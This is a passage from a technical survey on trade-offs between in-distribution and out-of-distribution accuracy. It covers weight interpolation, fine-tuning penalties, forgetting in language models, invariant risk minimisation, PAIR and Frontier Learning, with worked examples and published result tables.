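Kumar and colleagues predict that when spurious features reverse, the ensemble's OOD accuracy will lie between those of the standard and robust models. They tested this on three artificial shifts of this kind, and the ensemble did lose its advantage. A calibrated ensemble can therefore remove an apparent trade-off when a shortcut disappears or weakens, but not when the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

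### A different mixture for each input

WiSE-FT mixes the two networks' weights in the same proportion for every input. *DaWin* (2024) sets the proportion separately for each input, using the entropy of their predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels, so low entropy means a confident prediction, which DaWin treats as a sign of expertise. The method needs no labels or further training, but it must run both original networks before mixing their weights, which takes more computation than using a fixed mixture.

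The aim of choosing $a$ separately for each input is to achieve better accuracy trade-offs than any fixed value of $a$ allows. For example, a sketch might receive mostly pretrained weights and an ordinary photograph mostly fine-tuned ones. As evidence, *DaWin* reports that the entropy of a network's predictions correlates strongly with its actual loss, and that the per-input mixtures have lower entropy than a fixed mixture.

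But lower entropy does not guarantee higher accuracy. In the shape-and-colour example, a 90% prediction from colour has an entropy of 0.33 and a 75% prediction from shape has an entropy of 0.56, so the rule favours colour even after the correlation between colour and the label has reversed. Like a calibrated ensemble, this method can push the frontier outward only if the more confident network is usually right.

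### Penalties during fine-tuning

Another family of methods changes fine-tuning itself by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained network. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta, \theta_0),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two networks and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ usually keeps more of the pretrained network's behaviour and allows less learning. Like $a$ in weight interpolation, it can move a model along a frontier, but each new value requires another training run.

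The methods differ mainly in how they measure distance. L2-SP uses the squared difference between the two networks' weights. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a poor measure, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on predictions. Its method, FRR-FT, randomly distorts the training images to simulate OOD data and penalises the squared difference between the two networks' outputs on them. A second penalty discourages changes in the fine-tuned network's prediction when an image is distorted.

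Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, use self-distillation, in which the network being fine-tuned (the student) learns partly from the outputs of a related network (the teacher). They first analyse a simplified linear model. Let $P$ project onto the directions that the fine-tuning images span, and let $W^\star$ be the best weights for the new task in those directions. Starting from pretrained weights $W_0$, ordinary fine-tuning ends at $W_0(I - P) + W^\star$. With the pretrained network as a fixed teacher, fine-tuning ends at

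$$W_0\left(I - \tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}P\right) + \tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}\,W^\star.$$

Setting $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$ gives exactly the formula for interpolating between $W_0$ and the ordinary fine-tuned weights, with $\lambda = 1$ corresponding to an even mixture. In the linear model, distillation from a fixed teacher therefore traces the same curve as WiSE-FT and cannot improve on it.

TRACER replaces the fixed teacher with an average of all the student's earlier weights that emphasizes those from the beginning and end of training. Many earlier methods average mainly over recent steps, so the teacher converges to the student and stops influencing it. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, a student trained with their teacher still reaches $W^\star$ in the directions of the fine-tuning data. But ordinary fine-tuning reaches the same weights, so the theorem alone cannot explain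 higher OOD accuracy. The explanation must lie in what the teacher does before training converges or in the nonlinear behaviour of real networks.

Both papers report ImageNet results for CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP. Their average OOD accuracies for the zero-shot network are almost identical. The table lists ID accuracy, then average OOD accuracy. CaRot and Lipsum-FT are other methods that add penalties, and Model Stock averages weights.

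| Method | FRR-FT comparison, ID / OOD | TRACER comparison, ID / OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.33% / 59.44% | 68.33% / 59.46% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.27% / 54.10% | 82.83% / 57.08% |
| L2-SP | 75.52% / 62.37% | 82.87% / 57.34% |
| Lipsum-FT | 81.39% / 54.62% | 83.33% / 62.70% |
| CaRot | 82.76% / 58.94% | 83.16% / 64.03% |
| Model Stock | – | 84.07% / 62.40% |
| FRR-FT | 83.28% / 63.04% | – |
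| TRACER | – | 82.76% / 65.46% |

FRR-FT dominates every other method in its own comparison, including on two additional CLIP networks. It is still unclear whether FRR-FT pushes the frontier outward, because the baselines differ greatly between its paper and TRACER's. CaRot's OOD accuracy is 5 points higher in TRACER's comparison, where it exceeds FRR-FT's 63.04%. The papers used different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, so we can't tell from their results whether FRR-FT or TRACER is better.

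The two L2-SP results show that a penalty can trade one kind of accuracy for the other without pushing the frontier outward. One run has 7.35 points more ID accuracy and the other has 5.03 points more OOD accuracy. The difference is most likely due to a stronger penalty in the first comparison, although the other training settings differed too.

TRACER has the highest OOD accuracy in its comparison but lower ID accuracy than CaRot, Lipsum-FT and Model Stock. None of these four methods dominates another. TRACER extends the observed frontier at the OOD end, and a developer who switches to it from Model Stock loses 1.31 points of ID accuracy and gains 3.06 points of OOD accuracy. TRACER's ID accuracy is 0.07 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, a difference no larger than the variation between random seeds.

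The pattern was similar on the larger ViT-L/14, where TRACER scored 86.27% ID and 75.32% OOD against CaRot's 86.95% and 74.13%. On a ResNet-50 version of CLIP it was ahead of CaRot on both, but only by 0.02 points OOD. (These OOD averages also include ObjectNet.)

Neither paper's main comparison includes WiSE-FT, although a developer can interpolate between the pretrained network and a network fine-tuned by almost any method. Each row in the table would then become a curve of in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy. A method that looks worse as a single network might have the better curve, so comparing single networks doesn't fully show which method offers the better tradeoff.

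Fine-tuning can raise both ID and OOD accuracy when the pretrained network has little of either to lose. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on wildlife photographs, where the zero-shot network's accuracy was only 10.55% ID and 15.23% OOD. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these figures to 69.59% and 64.13%, and FRR-FT raised them to 81.06% and 78.29%.

### Frontiers under deliberate attack

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, measured whole frontiers for seven ways of fine-tuning an image network pretrained on 14 million pictures, testing it repeatedly during training. Their main shift was adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker changes each image very slightly to make the network misclassify it.

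On Caltech-256, a set of everyday object categories, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for several methods. Accuracy on attacked images rose to about 25% at around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Stopping early therefore moves a network along this frontier. Li and colleagues scored each method by the area under the frontier formed by its undominated checkpoints, with a larger area being better. This score is similar to the hypervolume described earlier.

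| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit (only constant terms) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter (small added modules) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Last layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| All layers | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit did best on the two simpler datasets. Compacter did best on the other three, though it beat BitFit by only 0.01. The choice of what to train can thus push this frontier outward, but no choice was best on every dataset. The paper's text gives Compacter's lead over the average on Caltech-256 as 57.5%, which is the figure for the dog dataset. Its table implies a lead of 24% on Caltech-256.

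These frontiers do not describe an ordinary change of data source, because the attacker designs the perturbation for each network separately, so two checkpoints face different shifted images. In a separate test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on other styles. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then levelled off, with no trade-off between them. OOD accuracy was highest when all the layers were trained and lowest when only the last layer was.

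That result seems to conflict with the CLIP experiments, where training all the layers lowered OOD accuracy. A likely reason is that this network had no zero-shot classifier. Its last layer started from random weights, so it had no accuracy to lose in any style before fine-tuning.

### Forgetting in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on one task can make it worse at others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They plotted accuracy on the new task against average performance on six unrelated benchmarks, which tested knowledge, common sense, coding and other skills the model already had.

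Shenfeld and colleagues compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. For each kind, they trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the frontier.

As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the earlier tasks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones. Changing the settings moved a model along each method's frontier, and switching to reinforcement learning moved the observed frontier outward. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference between the two methods.

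The earlier tasks are separate from the new task, not shifted versions of it. A prompt usually makes clear whether the model should solve an equation or write code, so improving on one task need not reduce accuracy on the other. In the shape-and-colour example, by contrast, the same image requires different answers on the two distributions. The falling frontier for supervised fine-tuning therefore results more from how training changes the model than from a necessary conflict between the tasks.

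Shenfeld and colleagues trace forgetting to how far the model's answers on the new task move from those it gave before. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ give the probability of answer $y$ before and after fine-tuning, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. The measure needs no data from earlier tasks.

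To test the idea, they trained a small network to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever kind of training they used. The size of the change in weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. That supports the argument against penalising distance between weights, although a squared distance between outputs did no better, at 56%.

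The digit task also shows why the two kinds of training differ. Suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns 50% probability to "4", 10% to "8" and 40% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards only even answers, so it tends to preserve the ratio between them and ends near 83% for "4" and 17% for "8". If the example answers for supervised fine-tuning happen to be "8", the network ends near 100% for "8". Both results are fully accurate, but the second is much further from the original network.

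Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully accurate solution. The theorem uses the KL divergence with $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ exchanged, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the experiment (93%). It also assumes that any average of two available models is also available, which may not hold for a network of fixed size.

Supervised fine-tuning can match or improve on reinforcement learning's frontier if the training answers are chosen well. In the digit task, the researchers calculated which fully accurate answers would change the network least, and supervised fine-tuning on those answers retained more than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off.

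In a concurrent paper, Lai and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to learning from wrong answers. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that, on the chemistry questions, a version trained only on the model's own correct answers retained about as much as the full method. A method that learned from another model's wrong answers forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the advantage comes from using the model's own answers, at least on this task.

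The evidence for the KL measure is weaker in language models, where the curve explained 71% of the variation, compared with 96% in the digit experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates and leave open whether the relationship holds in much larger models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the 96% figure as a result across several kinds of training, although it comes from the digit experiment.

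## Why the robust model can lie off the training frontier

When a developer has no data from the target environment, the model they want may be worse than another model in every training environment, as the shape rule was on the coloured digits. A developer who traced the training frontier perfectly would then discard the model they want. Choosing it requires a criterion other than training risk.

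### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed such a criterion. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a model into a representation $\varphi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which predicts from those features. It looks for a representation on which a single classifier is the best one in every training environment:

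$$\min_{\varphi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\varphi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Under squared error, the best classifier predicts the average label for each value of the representation. The constraint therefore requires that average to be the same in all the training environments. On the coloured digits, shape satisfies the constraint because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each environment. Colour predicts it correctly 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, so the constraint rules colour out.

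Worst-case training cannot replace this constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions, a model that minimises the highest training risk is also a stationary point of a non-negatively weighted sum of the training risks. Group DRO therefore reaches a solution that some reweighting of the same environments could also give.

The constraint is hard to enforce in a neural network, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by $w = 1$ and adds a penalty if a different multiplier would lower the risk:

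$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{e} \left[ R_e(\varphi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\varphi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

Many later methods build on this penalty, as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) notes. On the coloured digits, Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
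| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 had an advantage in this comparison because its settings were the ones that did best when the test environment was included, while ERM's settings were arbitrary.

### A better predictor that training data would reject

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses a smaller example that allows an exact calculation. The data have a label $y$ and two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 1 or −1. The first feature differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second differs from it 11% of the time in one training environment and 40% of the time in the other. The two features differ from the label independently of each other.

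Under squared error, the best predictor that uses only the first feature is $0.8x_1$, because the average label when $x_1 = 1$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Its risk is $0.9 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1 \times 1.8^2 = 0.36$ in every environment.

Other predictors can take their sign from $x_1$ and use $x_2$ only to set their confidence. Let the output have size $a$ when the features agree and $b$ when they conflict. If the second feature is wrong with probability $q$, the risk is

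$$R_q = 0.9(1-q)(1-a)^2 + 0.1q(1+a)^2 + 0.9q(1-b)^2 + 0.1(1-q)(1+b)^2.$$

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Risk at $q=0.11$ | Risk at $q=0.4$ | Risk at $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Lowest average training risk | 0.927 | 0.510 | 0.272 | 0.375 | 0.552 |
| Lowest weighted training risk (0.17 and 0.83) | 0.887 | 0.658 | 0.306 | 0.356 | 0.444 |
| Satisfies the IRMv1 condition | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.765 |

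The third predictor dominates the invariant one on the training environments. But in a new environment where the second feature is wrong 90% of the time, its risk is 0.444, compared with 0.36 for the invariant predictor. The invariant predictor is better when the second feature is wrong more than about 42% of the time, which is just outside the training range.

All four predictors take their sign from $x_1$, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. They differ only in confidence, so a plot of accuracy would not show this trade-off.

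Minimizing a weighted average of the two training risks never gives the invariant predictor. A fixed predictor's risk is linear in $q$, so any such average is its risk at some $q$ between 0.11 and 0.4. The invariant predictor is optimal only at $q = 0.5$, where the second feature carries no information. Reaching $q = 0.5$ from these environments takes weights of about −0.34 and 1.34, which means counting higher risk in the first environment as a benefit. No method for tracing a frontier does this.

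### What the IRMv1 condition lets through

The full IRM constraint allows only two predictors in this example, $0.8x_1$ and the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 also accepts the last predictor in the table, because the derivative in its penalty is exactly zero in both environments. That predictor has an average training risk of 0.338, lower than the invariant predictor's 0.36, so a large $\lambda$ leads to it instead. Its risk at $q = 0.9$ is higher than the ERM predictor's.

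The penalty does not detect the problem because errors can cancel. In the first training environment, the best outputs are 0.973 when the features agree and 0.053 when they conflict. The outputs 0.956 and 0.294 are too small when the features agree and too large when they conflict, so multiplying both by the same number does not help. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) derives the corresponding condition for classification, which is also a single average per environment. Full IRM has a separate condition for each value of the representation.

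Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) discovered this failure in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* and showed that adding training environments may not fix it. The same wrong solution remains however many environments are added, if the second feature is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. They also trained neural networks on coloured digits with similar error rates, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 had clearly beaten ERM on the original digit problem.

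Even full IRM can choose a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which one invariant predictor has a risk of 0.94 in every environment and another has a risk of $0.94 + 0.18\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, the second predictor has the lower risk in each of them, so IRM selects it. In an environment with $\theta = 0.3$, its risk is 0.994, which is higher than the first predictor's.

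### Penalising differences in risk

The invariant predictor in the two-feature example has the same risk in both training environments, unlike the predictors that beat it. Krueger and colleagues' risk extrapolation (REx) uses this kind of difference. It minimises the highest weighted sum of training risks, where the weights must add up to 1 and can be negative down to a chosen limit. In the example, if the limit is −0.35 or lower, the solution is exactly the invariant predictor.

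The simpler version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks. With $m$ training environments, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} R_e(f) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \ldots, R_m(f)\big).$$

The dominating predictor in the table has an average training risk of 0.331 and a variance of 0.00064. The invariant predictor scores better once $\gamma$ exceeds about 45.

Equal risk is not the same as invariance, though, as an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. Let $y = x_1 + \epsilon$ and $x_2 = y + \eta$, where $\eta$ has variance 1. Both $x_1$ and $\epsilon$ have variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $y$ with $x_1$ is invariant and has risks of 10 and 20. Predicting $y$ with $x_2$ has a risk of 1 in both environments. Because this risk is lower and does not vary, $x_2$ has the better V-REx objective at every value of $\gamma$. If $\eta$ had variance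 100 in a new environment, the risk of predicting with $x_2$ would be 100.

IRMv1 gets this case right. The derivative in its penalty is 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$ in each environment. Among linear predictors, only $x_1$ and the constant zero have no penalty. The two penalties therefore fail on different problems, which is a reason to use both.

### Pareto invariant risk minimisation

Pareto invariant risk minimisation (PAIR), the method of Chen and colleagues, treats the average training risk and the two penalties as three separate objectives:

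$$\min_f \big(\,\text{average risk},\ \text{IRMv1 penalty},\ \text{V-REx penalty}\,\big).$$

Under this set of objectives, called IRMX, the invariant predictor in the two-feature example scores $(0.36, 0, 0)$. The last predictor in the table scores $(0.338, 0)$ on the first two objectives, so it would dominate the invariant predictor if those were the only two. It doesn't dominate under IRMX because its variance, the third objective, is 0.009 rather than 0.

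No other predictor dominates $(0.36, 0, 0)$ either. One that did would need equal risks in the two training environments. Since its risk is linear in $q$, it would then have the same risk at every $q$, including 0.5, where no predictor has a risk below 0.36 because the second feature is pure noise. The invariant predictor is therefore on the frontier of the enlarged set of objectives, although it is still off the frontier of the two training risks. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-feature problems of this kind, whatever the error rate of the first feature.

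The enlarged frontier now includes the invariant predictor, but it also includes the ERM solution, so we still need a way to choose between them. Minimizing a weighted sum of the three objectives never gives exactly the invariant predictor. Starting from that predictor, a slight use of $x_2$ lowers the average risk in proportion to the change, while both penalties rise only with the square of the change, so for any finite weights, a small enough change lowers the weighted sum.

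The optimiser, PAIR-o, first trains the network with ERM alone. It then uses the ratio-matching method of Mahapatra and Rajan to steer the three objectives toward a chosen proportion, recalculating their weights at each step. Chen and colleagues usually set preferences of 1 for the average risk, $10^{10}$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $10^{12}$ for the V-REx penalty. The aim is to make the product of each objective and its preference the same. With an average risk of 0.36, the target for the V-REx penalty is $3.6 \times 10^{-13}$, so in practice these preferences push both penalties as low as training allows.

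To save computation, PAIR-o can set the weights from the last layer's gradients alone, which gave about the same accuracy on the coloured digits. The table shows test accuracy on the original digits and on a modified version, where the digit's shape matches the label 90% of the time and IRMv1 should fail.

| Method | Original digits | Modified digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
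| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Weighted sum of the three objectives | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR-o | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Best possible | 75% | 90% |

PAIR-o clearly beats IRMv1 on the modified digits, but V-REx alone comes within a point of PAIR-o on both versions, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. This fits the calculation above, in which equal risks were enough to identify the invariant predictor. A regression task in which the label depends on only one of two inputs gives better evidence for combining the penalties. Neither IRMv1 nor V-REx alone removed the other input's influence on the predictions, but PAIR-o nearly did.

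### Results on natural shifts

Chen and colleagues also tested PAIR-o on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. In PovertyMap, the model estimates local wealth from satellite images, and in RxRx1 it predicts which genetic treatment the cells in a microscope image received. The last row shows the average rank among nine methods, where lower is better.

| Dataset and score | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Weighted sum | PAIR-o |
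|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3% | 64.2% | 71.5% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0% | 66.3% | 64.9% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3% | 30.0% | 27.2% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| iWildCam, F1 averaged over species | 30.8 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| PovertyMap, worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
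| Average rank | 4.50 | 7.67 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 2.17 |

PAIR-o has the best average rank of the nine methods, but it doesn't beat ERM on every dataset. It is ahead by 19 points on CivilComments and 3 on FMoW, behind on iWildCam and RxRx1, and ahead on the other two by less than the variation between runs. IRMv1 alone does worse than ERM on five of the six datasets, and V-REx does worse on four. On RxRx1, both have about a quarter of ERM's accuracy.

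PAIR also includes a selection rule, PAIR-s, which applies the same idea to models that are already trained. It picks the model whose risk and invariance penalties come closest to the preferred proportion, rather than the one with the highest validation accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested it with several training methods on three datasets from DomainBed, the test suite introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, and reported the change in accuracy on the worst environment.

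The largest gain was for IRMv1 on the coloured digits, where worst-environment accuracy rose from 9.9% to 24.2%. (The paper's text gives the gains as "up to 10%", but its results include this 14.3-point gain.) The selected model's worst-environment accuracy was still far below the 50% that guessing would achieve, and its accuracy in the other two environments fell by 5 and 8 points.

Gains were much smaller on natural images. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, PAIR-s raised IRMv1's worst-location accuracy from 35.6% to 37.0%, but average accuracy fell from 44.9% to 41.1%. The rule led to a different point on a frontier between average and worst-case accuracy, and a developer might reasonably prefer either result.

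### The record against ordinary training

The weak results of IRMv1 and V-REx on WILDS are typical. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods based on invariance, feature alignment and data augmentation have not consistently beaten ERM in fair comparisons. Recent figures for IRM are worse. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) list OOD accuracies for four DomainBed datasets in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, all with the same type of network. Fishr is a later method that penalises differences in gradient variance between environments.

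| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.8% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.6% | 58.2% | 68.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2% | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| DomainNet | 41.6% | 30.6% | 41.7% |

PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and each test leaves one style out of training. IRM nearly matches ERM on photographs (95.8% against 95.9% accuracy) and trails it most on sketches (71.1% against 77.1%), the style least like the others.

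The size of the deficit depends on how researchers tune and select the models. In Chen and colleagues' DomainBed results, with models selected on data from the test style, IRMv1 averages 84.5% on PACS and ERM averages 84.8%. The gap between them on TerraIncognita is 1.5 points, compared with 8.5 in the newer list. IRM is behind in all four comparisons, but only some suggest that it reduces accuracy seriously. Fishr's results also show that comparing environments during training need not reduce accuracy, though its lead on two of the datasets is tiny.

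### Explanations for the weak record

On many image benchmarks there may be little for an invariance penalty to fix. Arjovsky and colleagues observed in 2019 that when people label pictures by looking at them, the picture nearly determines the label, and this relation is stable across environments. For example, a sketch of a dog is labelled a dog in all of them. One model can then be the best in every environment, so the training frontier doesn't exclude it and ERM has a good chance of finding it. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts. The penalties did best where researchers had built a reversal into the data, as in the coloured digits, or where models were scored on their worst group, as in CivilComments.

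Where spurious features do matter, there are usually too few environments to identify them. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that IRMv1 is guaranteed to find the best invariant classifier only if training environments outnumber spurious features. PACS has three training environments per test, and a photograph can easily contain more than three spurious features.

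Limited data also cause problems, because a relation that is identical in two environments will look slightly different in two samples. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing the error rates in three environments with two features each by at most half a percentage point. When the IRMv1 condition was enforced exactly, the only remaining solution was to predict zero for every input. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such noise, but there is no established way to choose it. Chen and colleagues find that the penalty can easily be too weak to enforce invariance or so strong that the network fails to learn useful features.

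Nguyen and colleagues argue that requiring invariance across all environments discards features useful in only some of them. They prove that if the features for each class must have the same distribution in every environment, adding environments can only reduce the information that the features carry about the label. The proof alone doesn't show harm, since dropping colour from the coloured digits also loses information about the label in training. Their experiments on PACS give more direct evidence. A network with several expert modules scored 89.1% without any alignment between environments, 87.1% with all the environments aligned, and 90.9% when each module aligned only some. However, this alignment concerns the distribution of features given the label, while IRM concerns the label given the features, so the result applies to IRM only by analogy.

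Vuong and colleagues also think that these methods discard too much information. They argue that a representation must keep all the information in the invariant features, and that alignment can lose some of it when removing spurious features. They report that ensembles beat ERM by a large margin, and argue that combining networks helps preserve the invariant features.

Their analysis defines the desired model as one with the lowest possible risk in every environment, so the first necessary condition is that the model be optimal in each training environment. The invariant predictor in the two-feature example fails this condition, since its risk of 0.36 is well above the lowest possible risk of 0.23 in the first environment. The condition is sensible when spurious features add no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. When they do add information, as $x_2$ does,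 a developer who insists on optimality in training will reject the predictor whose confidence stays accurate when $x_2$ reverses.

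## Combining models when labelled target data exist

A developer with labelled target data can check which features stay reliable instead of guessing. But the sample is often too small to train a good model from scratch, and picking the best existing model discards what the others have learned. The developer can instead use the labels to combine the existing models. The methods below learn the combination rule from labelled data, whereas weight interpolation and calibrated ensembles use a simple fixed rule.

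### Frontier Learning

Dong and colleagues' method, Frontier Learning, starts with a library of three kinds of candidate models. A zero-shot model learns from source data, such as another hospital's records, and is used on the target unchanged. A fine-tuned model also learns from source data first but continues training on target labels. A directly trained model learns from target labels alone.

What a candidate contributes depends on how much access the developer has to it. If the model is a white box, the developer can read its internal representation $r_m(x)$, the list of features that its last hidden layer computes from an input. If it is a black box, such as a vendor's model behind an online service, the developer sees only its output $q_m(x)$. Frontier Learning joins these lists end to end:

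$$\Psi(x) = [\psi_1(x);\ \ldots;\ \psi_M(x)], \qquad \psi_m(x) = r_m(x) \ \text{or}\ q_m(x).$$

For example, if a hospital's own network produces 256 hidden features for each X-ray and a vendor's model returns one risk score, together they give 257 numbers per X-ray.

The candidates then stay fixed, and the developer fits a linear model $g_\theta$ to the joined list, using $n$ labelled target examples:

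$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i,\, g_\theta(\Psi(x_i))\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

For classification, $g_\theta$ is a logistic regression. The developer chooses the ridge penalty $\lambda$ using validation data. A larger penalty limits the influence of candidates that help little on the target.

### What the guarantee covers

The method comes with a guarantee about the training sample. Let $\hat R_T$ be the average loss on the target examples used to fit $\theta$. If the linear model can reproduce every candidate $f_m$, then

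$$\min_\theta \hat R_T(g_\theta \circ \Psi) \le \hat R_T(f_m) \quad \text{for every candidate } m.$$

The linear model can reproduce candidate $m$ by giving the other candidates zero weight, so the weights that minimize training risk cannot give a higher training risk than candidate $m$ has.

The penalty makes the guarantee approximate. If the weights $\theta_m$ copy candidate $m$, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

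$$\hat R_T(\hat\theta) \le \hat R_T(f_m) + \lambda\big(\lVert\theta_m\rVert^2 - \lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2\big).$$

Suppose the only candidate predicts every training label exactly, and the labels have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best weight on its prediction is $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, and the training risk rises from 0 to about 0.008.

Second, if a candidate contributes only its representation $r_m(x)$, the linear model can reproduce its predictions $c_m(r_m(x))$ only if $g_\theta$ can take the form of the candidate's final stage $c_m$. For example, if the representation is a single number $r$ and the candidate predicts $r^2$, no linear function of $r$ gives the same predictions. In regression, the linear model can copy a black-box output by giving it a weight of 1. In classification, a logistic regression can copy a candidate's unnormalised class scores, but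 if the candidate returns probabilities, the logistic regression generally cannot reproduce them exactly.

Even when the guarantee holds exactly, it does not bound the risk on new target data, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a fine-tuned network has memorised the target training labels, so its squared error is 0 on the training data but 0.5 on new target data. A zero-shot model has a squared error of 0.2 on both. Without a penalty, a linear combination fitted to the training labels can put all its weight on the network. The combination's training risk is then 0, as good as any candidate's, but its risk on new target data is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the zero-shot model alone.

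This danger is relevant to the experiments of Dong and colleagues, who fit the linear model on the same target examples they used to train the fine-tuned and direct candidates. Choosing $\lambda$ on separate validation data gives some protection. But the same penalty applies to all the weights, so it cannot target only the features that seem predictive because a network memorised its training labels.

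In the experiments in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), the candidates were linear models on CLIP image features, trained on every subset of three source environments with ERM, IRM or group DRO. Minimising empirical risk over these candidates led to negative transfer, meaning a higher target error than a model trained on the target sample alone, even though that target-only model was one of the candidates. The paper's own algorithm avoided negative transfer, and its error moved from the best candidate's toward the target-only model's as the target sample grew.

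### Simulated candidates with different inputs

Dong and colleagues first tested Frontier Learning on a simulated regression task with 30 inputs. The label is the sum of the squared inputs and the products of neighbouring pairs ($x_1x_2$, $x_3x_4$ and so on), plus a little noise. The source model had 8,000 training examples and the target models had 3,000. Each model used only some of the inputs. When the source and target models shared none, the source model used inputs 1 to 15 and the target models used 16 to 30. The table gives the mean squared error on new target data, averaged over 100 repetitions.

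| Shared inputs | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Direct | Frontier Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8359 | 0.8635 | 0.8576 | 0.0889 |
| 10 | 0.5746 | 0.5784 | 0.6160 | 0.1212 |
| 20 | 0.3090 | 0.3403 | 0.4090 | 0.1316 |
| 30 | 0.0687 | 0.0608 | 0.2439 | 0.0555 |

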